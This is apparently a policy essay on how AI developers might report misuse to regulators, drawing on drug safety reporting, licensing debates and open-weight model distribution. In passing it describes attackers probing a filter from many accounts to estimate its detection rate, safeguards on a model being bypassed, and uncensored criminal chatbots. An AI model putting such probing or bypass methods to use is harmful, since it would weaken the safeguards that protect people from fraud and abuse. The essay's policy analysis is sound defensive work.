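Developers may have outside auditors before Congress acts. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), a White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors. If the auditors' work includes misuse monitoring, they could check how hard a developer looks for misuse as well as what it finds. Good rules can then largely solve the problem of developers' incentive not to look, provided developers don't decide for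 themselves how much looking is enough.

### What to publish and what to withhold

If an AI developer publishes which attacks its filter misses, attackers learn what to try, whereas publishing how often a drug causes a rash does not make rashes more common.

Developers already disclose a good deal about misuse. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes accounts that invented American and Chinese immigrant personas to encourage an influencer's criticism of the United States. They also asked ChatGPT for code to automate logins on several social networks and had it extract usernames from text. Other platforms can use the report to look for the same pattern, but the accounts' operators can also read it and learn which of their habits OpenAI noticed.

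Secrecy is less useful against persistent attackers, because they can experiment. If someone tries a trick from 20 separate accounts and the developer blocks none of them, they can be 95% confident that the developer catches the trick less than about 14% of the time. This assumes that the developer blocks accounts quickly and judges each one separately. A beginner with one account can't learn much this way, so a published table of detection rates for each technique would help beginners most.

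In the EU, drug companies give regulators a full risk management plan that includes a separate summary for the public. This is a good starting point for AI misuse reporting. Authorities that release drug documents mainly withhold commercial secrets and personal data, but an AI regulator would also have to withhold anything that would help an attacker, such as the detection rate for each technique.

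The regulator should make the final decision about what to withhold, because a developer could describe almost any embarrassing fact as useful to attackers. In the United States, the FDA prepares companies' internal documents for public release and adds its own analysis, which the AI Now Institute says sometimes challenges the company's conclusions. Stein and colleagues warn that where governments have promised full confidentiality for monitoring after release, commercial interests can conflict with public safety. Outsiders learned most of what they know about the fentanyl programme's failings through a freedom of information request, and they should not have to rely on such requests for AI.

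Larkfield describes a weakness publicly only after fixing it, but some weaknesses may never have a complete fix, and a developer could then keep them secret forever. The regulator would prevent this by reconsidering each secret on a fixed date, perhaps two years after the report. With these changes, the drug model of a confidential report and a public summary suits AI quite well.

### Attackers who adapt and move

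Unlike drug side effects, attackers adapt to safeguards. IT Brew (2025) reports that people behind harmful operations had started to remove signs of AI from their text, for instance by deleting em-dashes by hand before publishing it. A blood test that detects a shortage of white cells will still work next year, but a filter's score covers only the tricks that testers knew when they ran the test. Developers should therefore date every result, repeat old tests and add new attacks in each reporting period, though even then a regulator can't rely on a result that is many months old.

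Attackers also use more than one company's models. Axios' *Foreign adversaries are using multiple AI tools to power hacks* (2025) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had each caught the same actor, which suggests that it used both companies' models. Chinese-language accounts that OpenAI banned had used ChatGPT to research how to automate phishing with a DeepSeek model. The head of Resemble AI told IT Brew that attackers switch models when they get banned. His company sells deepfake detection, so it benefits if bans seem inadequate, but OpenAI wrote in February 2026 that threat activity is seldom limited to one platform.

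Nobody has published a good estimate of how many banned users move to another company, and the number could greatly change how a regulator reads a report. Suppose one developer improves its filter and its fraud cases fall from 1,000 to 400, while a competitor's rise from 500 to 950. The first developer's cases have fallen by 60%, but the total has fallen by only 10%, from 1,500 to 1,350. If the competitor doesn't report, the regulator sees only the 60% drop. A regulator could also overcount, because a group that uses two companies' models at the same time will appear in both reports.

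Common reporting dates and shared categories would help, but they can't show whether the competitor's new fraudsters are the same people another company saw earlier. To find out, the companies would have to compare details such as payment methods and web addresses, but they may fear that doing so would break antitrust law.

A July 2026 bill, the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act, would create an exemption for companies that share information in good faith and only to prevent, investigate or reduce an AI security risk, according to *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (2026), from Senator Schiff's office. The Attorney General could go to court to stop a company that abused the exemption.

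The bill would allow AI companies to share information but not require it, while drug companies must send their cases to a common European database. The bill also focuses mainly on national security. Its supporters mention cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control over models and foreign adversaries, so it might not cover an ordinary romance scam.

A ban can be worthwhile even if the attacker moves, because an attacker who has to settle for a weaker model may do less damage. A regulator could test this by giving both models the same tasks. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) explains that criminals, like everyone else, use models hosted by AI companies because these are convenient and the most capable. Shared reporting can therefore solve much of the problem of switching, but only among the companies that take part.

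### The licence behind the drug report

Drug companies complete long reports on time partly because they need the regulator's permission to sell their products. The AI Now Institute considers this control over market entry the main source of the FDA's power. The FDA can also refuse to approve a company's future products, which gives the company a reason to cooperate on its existing ones. But the institute finds that the FDA's ability to act drops significantly once a drug is on sale. Companies submit periodic reports at this stage, when the FDA is weaker, so the reporting depends on the power that licensing gives the regulator.

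American drug law shows how much difference licensing made. The Food and Drugs Act of 1906 set rules for labels. According to Noema's *We Need An FDA For Artificial Intelligence*, government chemists tested Clark Stanley's snake-oil liniment in 1916 and found that it was mostly mineral oil. Stanley paid a $20 fine. In 1937, a liquid medicine made with a poisonous solvent killed more than 100 people. In 1938, Congress required companies to submit evidence that a new drug was safe before selling it. The state AI laws in California, New York and Illinois are closer to the 1906 law than to the 1938 one, because they require documents and punish false ones but don't require developers to get permission before releasing a model.

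#### The case for approval, and the objections

*Certified Safe* (2024) sets out in detail how an approval system could work, based mainly on how American regulators certify aircraft. A developer would need authorisation before training a model above a certain computing threshold. During training, the regulator would specify requirements for release, and the developer would plan an experiment to test each one. After training, the developer would run the experiments and the regulator would check the results. The regulator would then issue a card stating how the developer could release the model and which safety measures had to continue afterwards. A periodic misuse report could be one of those measures.

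Gailmard and colleagues place Carpenter and Ezell's *An FDA for AI?* (2024) at the approval end of a range of proposals that also includes licensing, disclosure and audits before release. They add that critics of several of these approaches see a persistent mismatch between the harms the rules are meant to address and what the rules achieve.

Other critics oppose approval because of the burdens it would impose. R Street Institute's *The Problem with AI Licensing & an “FDA for Algorithms”* is an early example. Out of Control's *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* argues that delaying a frontier model could do more harm than delaying a treatment for a disease, because it could slow progress throughout the economy. It also argues that startups, university laboratories and open-source developers, unlike large companies, cannot afford lawyers and delays.

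The AI Now Institute is much more sympathetic to regulation but doubts that the approach would work for base models, because regulators may be unable to identify every harm in advance. This is a stronger objection than the one about cost. An aircraft has a limited number of ways to crash, and engineers have studied them for a century, so the excellent safety record of American airlines doesn't show that certification would work as well for AI.

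*Certified Safe* accepts much of this. The main difficulties it lists include deciding what a model must demonstrate, designing reliable experiments, and detecting developers that use an unapproved model internally. It recommends that governments and companies start improving their tests now, so that the tests are ready if approval becomes mandatory. It responds to the worry about small companies by arguing that dangerous capabilities require very large investments, so few models would need approval. That is persuasive for startups that build on other companies' models, but less so for a new company trying to compete at the frontier.

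Most of these objections don't apply to periodic reports. A developer files them after releasing a model, so they don't delay the release. The regulator also doesn't have to predict every possible misuse, because one purpose of the reports is to discover new kinds. The cost of compliance remains, but it would be small for a company that can afford to train a frontier model.

#### Power without a licence

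The US government can stop a model without a licensing law. Amazon researchers got around the safeguards of Anthropic's Fable 5 and used the model to help find software flaws. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic said this forced it to take both models offline for everyone. ABC News' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026) reports that the government had lifted the restrictions by the end of the month, although only approved American organisations regained access to Mythos 5. OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 Sol at the administration's request, under a vetting framework that was officially voluntary.

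The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, calls the result a licensing system in disguise. It complains that outsiders don't know what made the models too dangerous to release or what would make them safe enough. Cato opposes an FDA for AI because it expects that the industry would capture the regulator and that politicians would punish companies they dislike. But it concedes that a formal process would at least provide due process, some predictability and oversight by Congress. This strengthens the case for a standing plan like Larkfield's.

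Congress is considering two proposals for more formal powers, neither of which is law. According to Hashim and colleagues, the MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would let the Commerce Secretary block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous.

Requiring approval before release could make periodic reports much more effective. A frontier developer releases new models every few months, so a regulator could often refuse to approve the next one until the developer supplied any figures missing from its reports on the last. A drug company may go years without needing a new approval. The regulator would have to use this power carefully, because delaying a model with better safeguards would leave people using the old one for longer.

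A regulator also needs staff who can understand the reports. Gailmard and colleagues note that the US AI Safety Institute had a budget of $10 million in 2024, while Amazon made a single investment of $4 billion in Anthropic. Industry fees could pay for more staff, as they do at the FDA. But the AI Now Institute warns that the FDA must submit its budgets to the companies that pay the fees, which gives those companies influence over it.

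Changing a report's format cannot make up for a lack of legal power. The mismatch with drug regulation is smaller in the EU, where the Commission already has strong powers, than in the American states. Someone must have the power to demand missing data and to restrict a model when a safeguard fails, though this may not require a full licensing system.

### Models that anyone can download

Once people have downloaded a model's weights, its developer can't count the users, ban them or repair the safeguards on their copies. The closest parallel in medicine is a drug made in illegal laboratories. Authorities learn about such drugs from police seizures and hospital records, because no company can report on their use.

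Many people who use an open model don't run it themselves. *Who Owns This Agent?* points out that when they use one through a hosting company such as OpenRouter or Fireworks AI, each request still passes through that company and is linked to an account. Stein and colleagues note that a host also receives usage data when a business runs an open model on rented servers. The law could require the host, instead of the developer, to file the misuse report. This would work best for hosts that sell access to a ready-made model. A company that only rents out computers may not know which models its customers are running, and customers have good reasons to object if it tries to find out.

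Some misuse of open models is also visible from outside. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), a study of uncensored language models in cybercrime, searched seven directories of AI tools and identified 188 web applications that used 543 language models. The applications offered services ranging from erotic role-play, much of which is legal, to help with hacking and malicious code. One of them, Muah.AI, reportedly had more than 14,000 active users, many of whom paid $19.99 a month. A regulator can fairly easily find a service that advertises and takes payments. But the study also found experienced users on underground forums who taught newcomers to build their own alternatives to criminal chatbots such as WormGPT, and those private chatbots are much harder to find.

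Restricting harmful models on one website may also move them to another. *Monet* (2026) counts 23,947 image models tailored for harmful services, such as making sexual images, on eight distribution sites. When one of these sites, Civitai, tightened its policy on 23 April 2025, many such models remained available because they quickly appeared on CivArchive, which had no published content restrictions. CivArchive collects models from other sites, so it may have copied some of them itself, without their makers deciding to move them.

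Fourteen of the makers each made more than 100 models, together at least 6% of the total, so distribution sites could start by watching a few prolific accounts. But a count of available models measures only supply. One model may have produced a million abusive images and another none, and nobody can calculate a misuse rate without knowing how often people use each model.

Redesigning the periodic report cannot fill this gap for models that people run on their own computers. For these models, the most important assessment has to take place before release, while the developer can still keep the weights private. The developer should assume that someone will remove the safeguards, and should test what the model can do without them.

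The gap also affects reports on closed models. If a developer's fraud cases fall after it improves its filter, some of the fraudsters may have switched to a downloaded model that nobody monitors. Banks and police can count these frauds, but they usually can't tell which model, if any, wrote the scam emails.
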